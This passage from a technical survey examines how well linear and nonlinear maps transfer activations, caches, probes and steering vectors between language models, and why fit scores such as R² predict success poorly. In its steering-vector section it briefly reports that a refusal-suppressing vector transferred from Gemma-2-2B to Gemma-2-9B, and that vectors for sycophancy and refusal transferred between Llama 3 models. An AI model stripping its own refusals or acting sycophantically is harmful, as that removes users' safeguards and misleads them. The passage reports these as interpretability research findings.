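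This last comparison had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified. Moving from $x$ towards another activation $x_1$ means adding a multiple of $x_1 - x$, and the $-x$ in that difference partly erases the original activation. SAE errors needn't contain such a term. Lee and Heimersheim therefore took the difference between two unrelated activations, neither of them the original. For a mapped activation $\hat y$ with true target $y$, the same baseline would be

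$$y + \lVert \hat y - y\rVert\,\frac{y_1 - y_2}{\lVert y_1 - y_2\rVert},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are target activations from two other texts.

| Random error | Direction added to $x$ | Average effect on GPT-2's output at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Any, with equal probability | Smallest |
| Difference of two other activations | $x_1 - x_2$ | Larger |
| Towards another activation | $x_1 - x$ | Largest |

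Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's test and confirmed the gap between reconstructions and uniform noise. The gap mostly closed when they used differences between two other activations as the baseline instead. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the new baseline had nearly the same KL, but the match varied considerably across layers. Later authors sometimes say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates Lee and Heimersheim's result.

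They also found almost no difference between $x_1 - x_2$ for real activations and for synthetic ones with the same covariance. The $-x$ term therefore probably explains much of the greater sensitivity towards real activations that Heimersheim and Mendel had reported. Heimersheim has since noted in the earlier report that he is less confident in that result.

This account doesn't fit well with Salfati's earlier finding that GPT-2 was, on average, about equally sensitive to all 768 principal directions. If so, uniform noise shouldn't be especially mild. The results most likely differ because the perturbations differed in size. Salfati added only a little noise, whereas SAE errors may be large enough to leave the plateau around a real activation. In Heimersheim and Mendel's examples, the KL barely changed until they had rotated the activation by about 40°.

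### What the change of baseline means

The answer depends on which random errors the map is compared with, and no choice is neutral. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the map that gets only $x_1$ right makes an error of length 1, all of it in $x_2$, the coordinate the continuation uses. The small-error formula implies that uniform noise of that length does half as much damage on average. Noise with the activations' covariance does about a hundredth as much, because it falls almost entirely on $x_1$. This map would therefore look far worse compared with covariance-matched noise than with uniform noise. In GPT-2, matching the covariance made the SAEs look better, which suggests that the later layers respond more strongly in the directions where activations vary, at least for errors of this size.

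The replies weaken the claim that SAEs make uniquely harmful errors. In GPT-2 Small, the only model in these experiments, an SAE error has roughly the same effect as another shift of the same length along directions that real activations use. That is not very reassuring, because adding the baseline shift, $x_1 - x_2$, adds some of the content of one unrelated text and subtracts some of another's. An SAE error that only matches this baseline is about as harmful as contamination from unrelated text.

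In practice, the size of a map's error is still not enough to predict how much the output will change. Gurnee's reconstructions and random points were equally far from the true activations, so they had the same squared error, yet their KL differed by a factor of up to 4.5. Changing the baseline explains that difference but doesn't reduce it.

### What the errors contain

SAE errors are far from random, even if they are no worse than a well-chosen kind of noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to predict the errors from the original activations in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. An activation always determines its own SAE error, because the SAE computes the reconstruction from it, but it was surprising how much of the relationship was linear. On held-out tokens, the regression explained between 15% and 72%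 of the variance in the error vector, averaged over coordinates, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length.

Strong enough shrinkage would produce this pattern. An SAE that returned $0.9x$ would have an error of $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activations, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

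Affine maps between models have a related property. Regressing a least-squares map's errors on its *source* activations finds nothing on the fitting data, because the fit has already used every linear relationship. Regressing them on the *target* activations does find something. For coordinate $k$, write the error as $e_k = y_k - \hat y_k$. Least squares makes $e_k$ uncorrelated with $\hat y_k$, so the covariance of $e_k$ with $y_k$ equals the variance of $e_k$, and

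$$\mathrm{corr}(e_k, y_k)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{var}(e_k)}{\mathrm{var}(y_k)} = 1 - R^2_k .$$

If the map's $R^2$ for a coordinate is 0.2, the coordinate's true value accounts for 80% of the variance in the error for that coordinate. So where the fit is poor, the error is mostly signal that the map failed to reproduce. This error recurs whenever that signal is present, whereas uniform noise does not depend on the text.

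Later work suggests that better-targeted training can remove some of the predictable error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text only. These left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and linear regression predicted less of that error. The paper attributes the difference to linear structure that the general-purpose SAEs missed but could in principle have learned.

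SAEs can miss rare directions more often than common ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic 100-dimensional activations as sums of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, in each case mostly the common ones. The experiment doesn't measure damage, because no model uses these synthetic activations. But if a real model used a rare direction to recall, say, an unusual name, an SAE could lose that direction with hardly any effect on its average reconstruction accuracy.

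Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while forcing every decoder direction to stay close to its random starting value. These SAEs still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. A fairly high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

Combining plausible directions also doesn't guarantee a normal activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations from SAE latents, matching some of the latents' statistical and geometric properties. These synthetic activations resembled real ones more closely than simpler mixtures did, but lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. A mapped activation might lack them too, making it more sensitive to any further error.

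### When size is a useful guide

Within a single SAE, the size of an error can predict its effect fairly well. Engels and colleagues split the errors of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into the linearly predictable part and the remainder. They added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the SAE's increase in cross-entropy it removed. Each mostly removed about as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more from the predictable part. Size becomes an unreliable guide when errors come from different methods or point in very different kinds of direction.

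Lee and Heimersheim moved layer 6 activations along the error directions of SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and the KL stayed low until the shift reached a length of about 50. This is a large error with little effect, since two real activations at that layer are 82 apart on average.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who split vectors representing concepts into two parts, one built from directions that influence the model's output and the other containing the remainder. The first part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The experiments used proprietary models and apparently nobody has replicated them, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. In that test, a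 map that lost only the first part would still keep more than 90% of a typical vector's variance.

The same survey describes the reverse case, from Braun and colleagues. At one site they studied, the direction with the highest variance had no functional effect after the first token position. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for it, while an SAE trained on the model's output used two.

How concentrated an error is may also matter, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured an exponent of about 2.3 for concept directions. The exponent was about 2 for differences between random activations, the kind of baseline Lee and Heimersheim proposed. With an exponent of 2.3, a push along an even mixture of two concept directions has to be only about 5% longer than a push along one of them to have the same effect. If the same law held for an even mixture of 100 equally sensitive directions,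 the push would have to be $100^{1/2 - 1/2.3} \approx 1.35$ times as long. An error that falls mainly on one concept could therefore do more damage than we would expect from even the fairer random baseline.

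## Does a good fit predict success when activations are moved between language models?

A fit score would be useful if it predicted which maps will work, even if no perfect map exists because the two models encode partly different things. Heo and colleagues test this most directly, because they measured both fit and behaviour for maps between several pairs of models.

### Keys, values and the per-head map

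Each attention head computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the head compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, then uses the results to average their values $v_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

The attention weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and $o$ is the head's attention output. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so a model stores them in a cache. Another model can't use that cache directly, so if a service switches from a 14-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one halfway through a conversation, the larger model has to process the conversation from the start. Heo and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting the larger model's cache from the smaller model's.

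They fit two ridge regressions for each head in every target layer, one for its keys and one for its values. For each target layer, they choose the source layers that predict it best and join the keys (or values) of all the heads in those layers into one input. To map Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B, they use eight source layers, so 8,192 numbers per token predict the 128 numbers of one target key. The maps for this pair have 1.07 billion parameters in total.

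Models also rotate each key by angles that depend on the token's position. The mapper undoes the source model's rotation, applies the regression, and then applies the target model's rotation, so the regression doesn't have to account for position. The regression is fitted on calibration data from 500 web-text sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Taking every fourth token gives about 128,000 examples.

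A map is tested by giving the target model the mapped cache for a prompt and measuring the model's accuracy on a benchmark. Retention is this accuracy divided by the target's accuracy with its own cache. The main benchmark is HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short passage. Random guessing gets 25% accuracy, so a map that destroyed all the information would still have around 30% retention.

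### Calibration R² across pairs of models

Heo and colleagues tested six pairs of models from three families, in both directions. Across these 12 evaluations, the correlation between HellaSwag retention and the keys' $R^2$ on the calibration data was −0.20, so retention tended, if anything, to be slightly lower for maps with a higher $R^2$.

Two of the pairs had a key $R^2$ of 0.84. With Ministral 3B and 8B, each model kept 93% of its accuracy when it used the other's cache. With Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the larger model kept 94% when it used the smaller one's cache, but the smaller model kept only 37% when it used the larger one's, which left it with an accuracy of about 29%, barely above chance.

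The cosine similarity between the attention output from the mapped cache and the output from the true cache, averaged over heads and layers, predicted retention better, with a correlation of +0.57. Unlike $R^2$ for keys, this measure accounts for which queries the target model uses and how much weight each value gets.

Twelve evaluations are too few to establish much, however. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.57 runs from about 0 to 0.86, and the one for −0.20 runs from −0.69 to 0.42. The intervals overlap, and the evaluations aren't independent, because each pair of models appears twice and some models belong to several pairs. Even if the true correlation were 0.57, it would account for only about a third of the variance in retention. I'd treat the result as good evidence that calibration $R^2$ is unreliable for comparing pairs, but as weak evidence that attention-output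 cosine is a good replacement.

Both correlations also concern a single benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems that the model solves by writing out its reasoning. The small-to-large results on the two benchmarks were:

| Source → target | HellaSwag retention | GSM8K retention | GSM8K accuracy, mapped cache | GSM8K accuracy, source model alone |
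|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 95.6% | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 95.2% | 68.8% | 65.5% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 94.4% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 3B → 8B | 93.3% | 36.6% | 30.9% | 81.1% |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 68.0% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 81.1% |
| Ministral 8B → 14B | 58.7% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 84.4% |

The top four pairs look similar on HellaSwag, and in each of them the target with the mapped cache beat the source model alone. On GSM8K, the target did worse than the source model alone in all six pairs. With the Llama cache, the 70B model chose sensible endings almost as well as usual but lost more than four fifths of its accuracy on mathematics problems. A score that perfectly predicted HellaSwag retention would not have predicted that loss.

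Within one pair of models, $R^2$ is more useful. For the map from Qwen3 14B to 32B, the keys' $R^2$ was 0.56 with one source layer, 0.79 with eight and 0.85 with all. One layer was not enough for any pair the team tested. But with eight layers, the Qwen3 pair was already within 0.3 points of its best HellaSwag accuracy, so the further rise in $R^2$ barely improved it.

### R² on the test text

Calibration $R^2$ may have predicted success poorly partly because it measures the fit on calibration text rather than on the task's text. Heo and colleagues also computed $R^2$ on the HellaSwag tokens for four of the small-to-large pairs and got very different results. For Ministral 3B → 8B, the keys' $R^2$ dropped from 0.84 to −0.10, which is worse than always predicting the average key, but the target model still kept 93% of its accuracy.

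For the same four pairs, they replaced each ridge regression with a small nonlinear network (an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,024 units) and trained it on the same squared error.

| Source → target | Map | Key R² on HellaSwag | Value R² on HellaSwag | HellaSwag retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | Ridge | 0.75 | 0.56 | 97.6% |
| | MLP | 0.70 | 0.50 | 97.3% |
| Ministral 3B → 8B | Ridge | −0.10 | 0.59 | 93.3% |
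| | MLP | 0.67 | 0.50 | 91.8% |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | Ridge | −7.81 | 0.17 | 68.0% |
| | MLP | −0.19 | 0.44 | 92.3% |
| Ministral 8B → 14B | Ridge | −3.22 | 0.19 | 58.7% |
| | MLP | −0.14 | 0.56 | 95.5% |

The MLP recovered 24 and 37 points on the two pairs where ridge had failed. Those two failures had by far the lowest $R^2$ for keys on the test text, but above that level the keys' $R^2$ predicts little about retention. For Ministral 3B → 8B, the MLP raised the keys' $R^2$ from −0.10 to 0.67, but retention fell slightly. For Ministral 8B → 14B, retention was over 95% even though the MLP's $R^2$ for keys was still negative.

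In this table, the values' $R^2$ separates success from failure more cleanly than the keys' $R^2$, although Heo and colleagues concentrate on the keys. The values' $R^2$ was at least 0.44 in all six cases with over 90% retention and below 0.2 in the two failures. Eight results from four pairs are too few to rely on, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Suppose a map predicts the keys perfectly except that it adds the same vector $c$ to all of them. For a given query, every score then changes by the same amount, $q\cdot c/\sqrt d$, which the softmax cancels. If the squared length of $c$ is 1.1 times the variance of the keys, $R^2$ is −0.10 even though the attention weights are exactly right. (If the offset is added before the position-dependent rotation, this cancellation fails except in coordinates that rotate slowly.) The same error in the values does not cancel, because the attention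 weights add up to 1 and so $c$ is added in full to the attention output.

### Where the errors fall

Heo and colleagues explain the failures with a measure they call error concentration. For a given head, stack the target's queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$, with singular values $s_j$ and right singular vectors $u_j$. A large $s_j$ means that the queries have large components along $u_j$. For an error $e$ in a key, the concentration is

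$$C = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(u_j\cdot e)^2}{\tfrac1d\sum_j (u_j\cdot e)^2}, \qquad w_j = \frac{s_j^2}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where normalising the weights makes 1 the neutral value. The sum $\sum_j s_j^2(u_j\cdot e)^2$ equals $\lVert Qe\rVert^2$, the total squared change that the error causes in the head's scores before scaling. The measure is therefore a version of the earlier distinction between variance and sensitivity, applied to one head.

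In two dimensions, let the squared singular values be 9 and 1. An error entirely along the first direction has a concentration of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and an error of the same length along the second has a concentration of 0.2. Both errors reduce $R^2$ by the same amount, but the first produces nine times the squared change in the scores.

For values, the measure multiplies the squared error at each position by the square of that position's attention weight. The weight is squared because the output error is $\sum_i a_i e_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight and $e_i$ is the error at position $i$. If the errors at different positions are unrelated, the average squared length of the output error is $\sum_i a_i^2\lVert e_i\rVert^2$.

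On the two pairs where ridge had failed, the MLP lowered the keys' concentration by 2.3 and 2.7 and raised the attention-output cosine by 0.41 and 0.48. Heo and colleagues conclude that the placement of the errors, not their size, determines how much accuracy a pair retains. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the MLP also made the errors much smaller. Squared error divided by variance is $1-R^2$, so on the test text the keys' error fell by a factor of 7.4 for Ministral 3B → 14B and 3.7 for 8B → 14B. Either smaller errors or better placement could account for the recovery. Separating the two effects would require maps with equal squared error on the test text but different concentrations.

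In the remaining Ministral pair, 3B → 8B, better placement wasn't enough to raise accuracy. The MLP lowered the keys' concentration by 0.45 and raised the cosine by 0.07, but retention dropped by 1.5 points. Heo and colleagues suggest that the misplaced error in this pair was too small to matter.

### What the calibration text and the behavioural test change

The amount of calibration text had little effect on the Qwen3 14B → 32B results. HellaSwag accuracy was 79.1% with 50 sequences, 80.4% with 200 and 80.9% with 1,000, compared with 82.7% for the 32B model's own cache. At the same sampling rate, 50 sequences provide nearly 13,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about maps fitted on a few dozen activations.

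The kind of text used to fit the map mattered more. When Heo and colleagues used Wikipedia instead of the original web text, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 99.4% of its original level. With CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, it was 95.9%. HellaSwag dropped from 80.7% to 75.5%, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, dropped from 69.0% to 62.3%. A reading-comprehension benchmark improved slightly, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't change, so testing the code-trained map only on MMLU would have missed the drops.

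An average over tokens can hide a failure too. In one ablation, Heo and colleagues kept the same regression but omitted the final rotation of the keys. To measure perplexity, they gave the 32B model a mapped cache for the first 1,024 tokens of a passage and scored its predictions for the next 1,024. Perplexity rose only from 7.33 to 7.70, a loss increase of 0.05 nats per token. But MMLU accuracy fell from 78% to 26%, which is about chance, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 91% to 4%. Most next-token predictions probably depend mainly on recent words, and in the perplexity test the 32B model computed its own keys and values for those. Answering a question at the end of a long prompt depends much more on the mapped part.

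On three benchmarks not used to choose the number of source layers, the four better pairs retained between 97% and 100% on average. For Qwen3 14B → 32B, the gap between the mapped cache and the target's own grew by only 1.7 points over ten turns of a question-answering conversation. A linear map can therefore transfer a cache well enough for some uses, but calibration $R^2$ doesn't predict which model pairs or uses it will work for.

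### Affine maps between residual streams

A cache map supplies keys and values for every layer, and each prediction comes straight from the source. A stitched residual stream is a different test, because one mapped vector per position has to carry everything through all the remaining layers. Chen and colleagues ran this test on three pairs of models, cutting each model somewhere between a third and about four fifths of its depth. They trained an upward map $T_\uparrow$ from the small model to the large one together with a downward map $T_\downarrow$, minimising

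$$\lVert T_\uparrow a - b\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow b - a\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow a - a\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow b - b\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two models' activations on the same token. The first two terms are ordinary direct matching. The last two penalise the maps if they fail to undo each other. None of the terms involves the next-token loss.

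Their cross-entropies on web text, in nats, were:

| | Pythia 70M / 160M | GPT-2 Small / Medium | Gemma 2 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small → large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large → small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Small → large → small | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large → small → large | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Moving activations from the small model to the large one raised the cross-entropy loss by 27%, 11% and 39% over the large model's own. These percentages understate the effect. For Gemma, the loss rose by 0.92 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 2.5.

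Chen and colleagues read the results as fairly close to the original performance and suggest that the smaller model is the bottleneck. Information missing from the small model's activations may explain some of the loss, but it can't explain all of it. Gemma 2B gets a loss of 2.52 when it continues from its own activations, but the loss is 3.28 when those activations are mapped into the larger model and the larger model continues from there. The small model's activations therefore contain enough information for a much better result, and the stitched model doesn't use it. The Pythia pair has the same problem. Only the GPT-2 stitch does about as well as the small model alone.

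The results look much better for round trips, in which the vectors are mapped from the small model's space to the large one's and back. The loss rises by less than 1% in all three pairs. But the large model never runs on those vectors, so the round trip tests only whether the downward map can undo the upward one. It doesn't show that the large model's space represents the same content in the same way.

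Almost any map from the smaller model to the larger one would pass this round-trip test if paired with a suitable map back. Gemma 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 9B's have 3,584. Suppose the map up is a random matrix $W$ with 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns. Its columns are almost certainly linearly independent, so the matrix $(W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}$ recovers the original vector exactly, and the round trip doesn't raise the loss. Yet the larger model could not use the mapped vector, which is a random mixture of the original's coordinates. Chen and colleagues' maps also pass partly because they were trained to, since the third term of the training objective rewards this round trip.

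The good round-trip result still shows that mapping the Gemma vectors upward preserves nearly all the information the 2B model needs. Despite the 0.92-nat loss, the information is present in the mapped vectors, but in a form that the 9B model's later layers can't use well. The opposite trip, large → small → large, is a harder test because the vectors must pass through a narrower space. It raised Gemma's loss by 13%.

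### Retrieving the right activation and causing the right behaviour

Some researchers judge a map by retrieval rather than $R^2$. They map the source's activation for a prompt and check whether the nearest of the target's true activations belongs to the same prompt. Cárdenas Piepereit used small nonlinear networks instead of affine maps to map between the middle layers of models from different developers, and tested both retrieval and behaviour. With 20 candidate questions, retrieval was correct 45% of the time from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 50% from Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B and 45% from Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B. Chance is 5%, and untrained networks scored between 5% and 15%.

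In the causal test, the target model received only "Answer:" as its prompt. Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the activation at the last position with the mapped activation for a question, let the model write 25 tokens, and used the target model's activations to check whether the text was closer to that question than to the other 19. The control used the mapped activation of a wrong question. Each pair had 30 trials, from ten questions and three random seeds.

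| Pair | Retrieval of the activation | Generated text matches the question | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The pair with the best retrieval had no causal effect. The only positive result was seven successes in 30 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.047, and the trials aren't fully independent because each question was run with three seeds. Even in the successes, the output matched the question only loosely. The activation for a question about the square of 9 produced text about the area of a triangle, and the activation for a question about the wheels of a bicycle produced text about how many legs animals have.

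The failures with Mistral are also hard to interpret because the experiment doesn't test patching Mistral's own activation for the question into Mistral. If that also had no effect, the problem would lie with the test, since a single activation in the middle of a nearly empty prompt may not be enough to steer Mistral. Cárdenas Piepereit lists model size, instruction tuning, the choice of layer and the 4-bit compression of Mistral's weights as other possible causes. The experiment is a good reason not to infer behaviour from retrieval, but it can't establish why successful retrieval didn't lead to the expected behaviour.

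Retrieval is a weak test of fit. The mapped vector only has to be closer to the right activation than to the others, so it can pass while being far from all of them. If the candidate questions are about very different subjects, a map that preserves only the subject will often pass.

### Transferred probes

Probes give more encouraging results. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks, then applied them to activations mapped from the larger Pythia 160M. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia 160M.

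A linear probe is an easier test than a patch. Suppose the probe scores an activation $y$ by $w\cdot y$. If we use least squares to fit an affine map to all the dimensions of $y$ and apply the probe to the map's output $\hat y$, the score $w\cdot\hat y$ equals the prediction from a regression fitted directly to $w\cdot y$. The map therefore gives the best affine prediction of any linear score on the fitting data. Errors orthogonal to $w$ don't affect the score, and there are no later layers to amplify them.

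Success with a probe therefore requires only that the source predicts one direction reasonably well. A map can do this even if its overall fit is terrible. Sudakov and colleagues compared several ways of mapping between seven language models, 42 ordered pairs in all. They measured retrieval among 300 held-out prompts, then transferred a probe that detects whether a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. For maps from models with fewer layers to models with more, the results were:

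| Method | Correct prompt retrieved | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHA (their own method, which learns which layers to combine) | 80.8% | 0.693 |
| Relative depth (layers paired by depth, trained network) | 68.6% | 0.664 |
| Command-V (layers paired by depth, linear regression) | 62.7% | 0.601 |
| CKA (layers weighted by similarity) | 56.7% | 0.597 |
| HOT (optimal transport) | 3.7% | 0.652 |

AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the correct order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without HOT, the methods rank in the same order in both columns, so a better fit tended to help. MATCHA, which reconstructs the target's activations most accurately, also transfers the probe best. But HOT almost never retrieves the right prompt, and its probe still beats Command-V's, both here and in the other two groups of model pairs.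 HOT's outputs may be too blurred to identify a prompt but still preserve the order of examples along the probe's direction, which is all AUC measures.

### Transferred steering vectors

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted affine maps from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens and used them to transfer steering vectors. They measured how far each vector shifted the 9B model from one answer towards the other on multiple-choice tasks about a model's stated preferences. For most tasks, the effects of transferred vectors correlated closely with those of vectors computed directly in the 9B model. A transferred vector that suppresses refusals also worked much like one computed in the 9B model, though they averaged over only 15 responses at each steering strength.

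Other results are more mixed. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make a model answer in another language and transferred them between the same two sizes of Gemma. The vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few in between, and tended to do better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Bello and colleagues note that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

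Steering is easier than patching because the target model keeps its own activation. It computes with $y + \alpha\tilde v$, where $\tilde v$ is the transferred vector and $\alpha$ its strength, so the map only has to get one direction roughly right. Experimenters usually rescale the vector and try several strengths, which removes any error in its length. Suppose $\tilde v$ has a cosine of 0.5 with the native vector. Doubling the strength then gives the full push in the intended direction, along with an unwanted push at right angles to it. The unwanted push may do little harm, particularly if it falls in directions that have little effect on the model. Patching in an activation that has a cosine of 0.5 with the native one would usually disrupt the model's computation severely.

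A steering vector can transfer between models through a map that was never fitted to activations. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from the output vectors one model uses to score each token to those of another model. They then applied this map to steering vectors from the middle of the network. It transferred vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal between Llama 3 models, and a vector that reduces toxic text between GPT-2 models. Because the map wasn't fitted to hidden activations, its success can't be evidence that it reconstructs them.

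A transferred direction that has the intended effect can also have others. Chen and colleagues found an SAE feature in GPT-2 Small that makes an attention head attend more to the first token, and so less to the rest of the text. When they mapped the feature into GPT-2 Medium, it did the same to a head there, but it could also have the opposite effect in that model.

### Maps between final hidden states

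Affine maps work surprisingly well on a model's final hidden state. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) map this state into a second model's space and pass it to that model's output head, the matrix that turns activations into logits. On 100 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% with its own output head and 68% with that of Llama 3 8B. Some pairs could also write coherent text. AI judges gave the 11 best pairs between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 10, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for most of the larger models on their own.

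Mapping a source model's final hidden state into the target's output head is closer to transferring a probe than to patching a middle layer. Each logit is a linear function of the final hidden state, so a least-squares map gives the best affine prediction of every logit at once. At each step, the source model processes the text, and the target uses only its output head, without attention or further layers, to convert the result into a token.

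The accuracies fit this description, since they depend mostly on the source model. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states scored 68% through the output head of Gemma 3 270M, a much smaller model that scores 22% by itself. In the opposite direction, Gemma's hidden states scored 21% through Qwen's output head. The quality of the generated text also correlated with how similarly the two models split text into tokens, with a correlation of 0.90 across 23 pairs of larger models.

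The choice of fitting text also matters here. In a separate experiment with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, Gorbett and Jana trained a classifier on one model's vectors and applied it to mapped vectors from another. On TREC, a question classification task, accuracy for three model pairs was 94% to 97% when they fitted the maps on the task's training questions, but 58% to 66% when they used unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews. They describe the relationship between models as largely independent of the task, which seems too strong for TREC, although accuracy dropped less on some other tasks.

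Gorbett and Jana also tried earlier layers. Between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, maps at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth all scored 0% on MMLU, and they report a residual of about $10^{-12}$ for every layer. This residual can't be the distance between the mapped and true activations, so the result isn't clear evidence that a map can fit well and still fail. They fitted each map on 1.55 million token pairs with only about 4,000 adjustable numbers per output coordinate, and no affine map could match that many real activations almost perfectly. The residual more likely measures how precisely the computer solved the regression equations.

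The 0% scores are also hard to interpret. As Gorbett and Jana describe the procedure, the mapped middle-layer vector goes straight to the target's output head, skipping its remaining layers. Even the target's own middle-layer activations would probably produce poor answers that way. A test of whether middle layers can be aligned has to run the remaining layers, as happened in the Gemma stitches that increased the loss by 0.92 nats.

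## What changes when the map is fitted on few prompts?

An experimenter who reads one activation per prompt may have only fifty pairs of source and target activations, far fewer than were used to fit most of the maps in the previous section. With so few pairs, a map can fit its own data perfectly without capturing any relationship that holds for new prompts. Even a map that predicts activations well on new prompts may return a constant for most of the target's dimensions.

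### A perfect fit to anything

A straight line passes through any two points, so a perfect fit to two points is no evidence of a linear relationship. The same problem arises in higher dimensions when there are few prompts. If we subtract the mean from $n$ source activations, the resulting vectors sum to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. When the source width is at least $n-1$, they normally span exactly $n-1$ dimensions, and some affine map sends every source activation exactly to its target. $R^2$ on the fitting prompts is then 1 whatever the targets are, even if we shuffle them among the prompts.

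Many maps achieve this perfect fit. As *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes, the data determine a linear fit only up to the null space. We can add to $W$ any matrix that gives zero in the $n-1$ source directions the prompts cover, and the fit stays perfect while predictions on new prompts change arbitrarily. Standard least-squares routines return the minimum-norm solution, the $W$ with the smallest sum of squared entries. This solution maps every source direction orthogonal to those $n-1$ to zero.

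Having more pairs than dimensions rules out a guaranteed perfect fit, but $R^2$ on the fitting data can still be far too high. For a source of width 4,096 whose activations are Gaussian noise unrelated to the target, the approximate expected scores are:

| Activation pairs | R² on the fitting pairs | R² on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 4,000 | 1 | −42 |
| 8,193 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 128,000 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

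The map fitted on 4,000 pairs does far worse on new data than the one fitted on 50. When the number of pairs is close to the source width, some singular values of the source data are almost zero, and least squares divides by them.

### Fifty prompts at width 4,096

Suppose both models have width 4,096 and we record the last token of 50 prompts. The map has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and the targets supply 204,800. For a new source activation $h$, the minimum-norm map returns

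$$\hat y = \bar y + \sum_{i=1}^{50} c_i(h)\,(y_i - \bar y),$$

where the weights $c_i$ depend on $h$. The 50 deviations $y_i-\bar y$ add up to zero, so the outputs can vary in at most 49 directions. In the other 4,047, the map returns a constant.

Let $u$ be a target direction that separates French from English, and suppose all 50 prompts are English and have the same value $c$ along $u$. Every deviation then has zero component along $u$, so $u\cdot\hat y = c$ for any input. The continuation therefore receives a clear signal for English even when the input is French, the same kind of confident mistake that led to the 3.9-nat penalty in the earlier two-coordinate example.

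Features that always occur together cause a related problem. If every fitting prompt about a person is a question and every prompt about a city is a statement, the deviations contain only the combination of topic and sentence type. The map then has no separate direction for either feature, and it can't correctly represent a statement about a person.

These limits apply even when a perfect map exists. Suppose the source and target are the same layer of the same model, so the perfect map simply copies the activation. The minimum-norm map instead projects the activation onto the 49 directions that the prompts cover. If 8 directions share 95% of the variance equally and the other 4,088 share the remaining 5%, $R^2$ on new prompts is about 0.94, but the map keeps only about 1% of the variance in those 4,088 directions.

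A map fitted on 50 prompts would keep at most 49 directions, and they wouldn't be the best 49. In Salfati's GPT-2 test, perplexity rose sharply even with the best 64 directions kept, although that projection covered six blocks.

### What held-out prompts catch and what they miss

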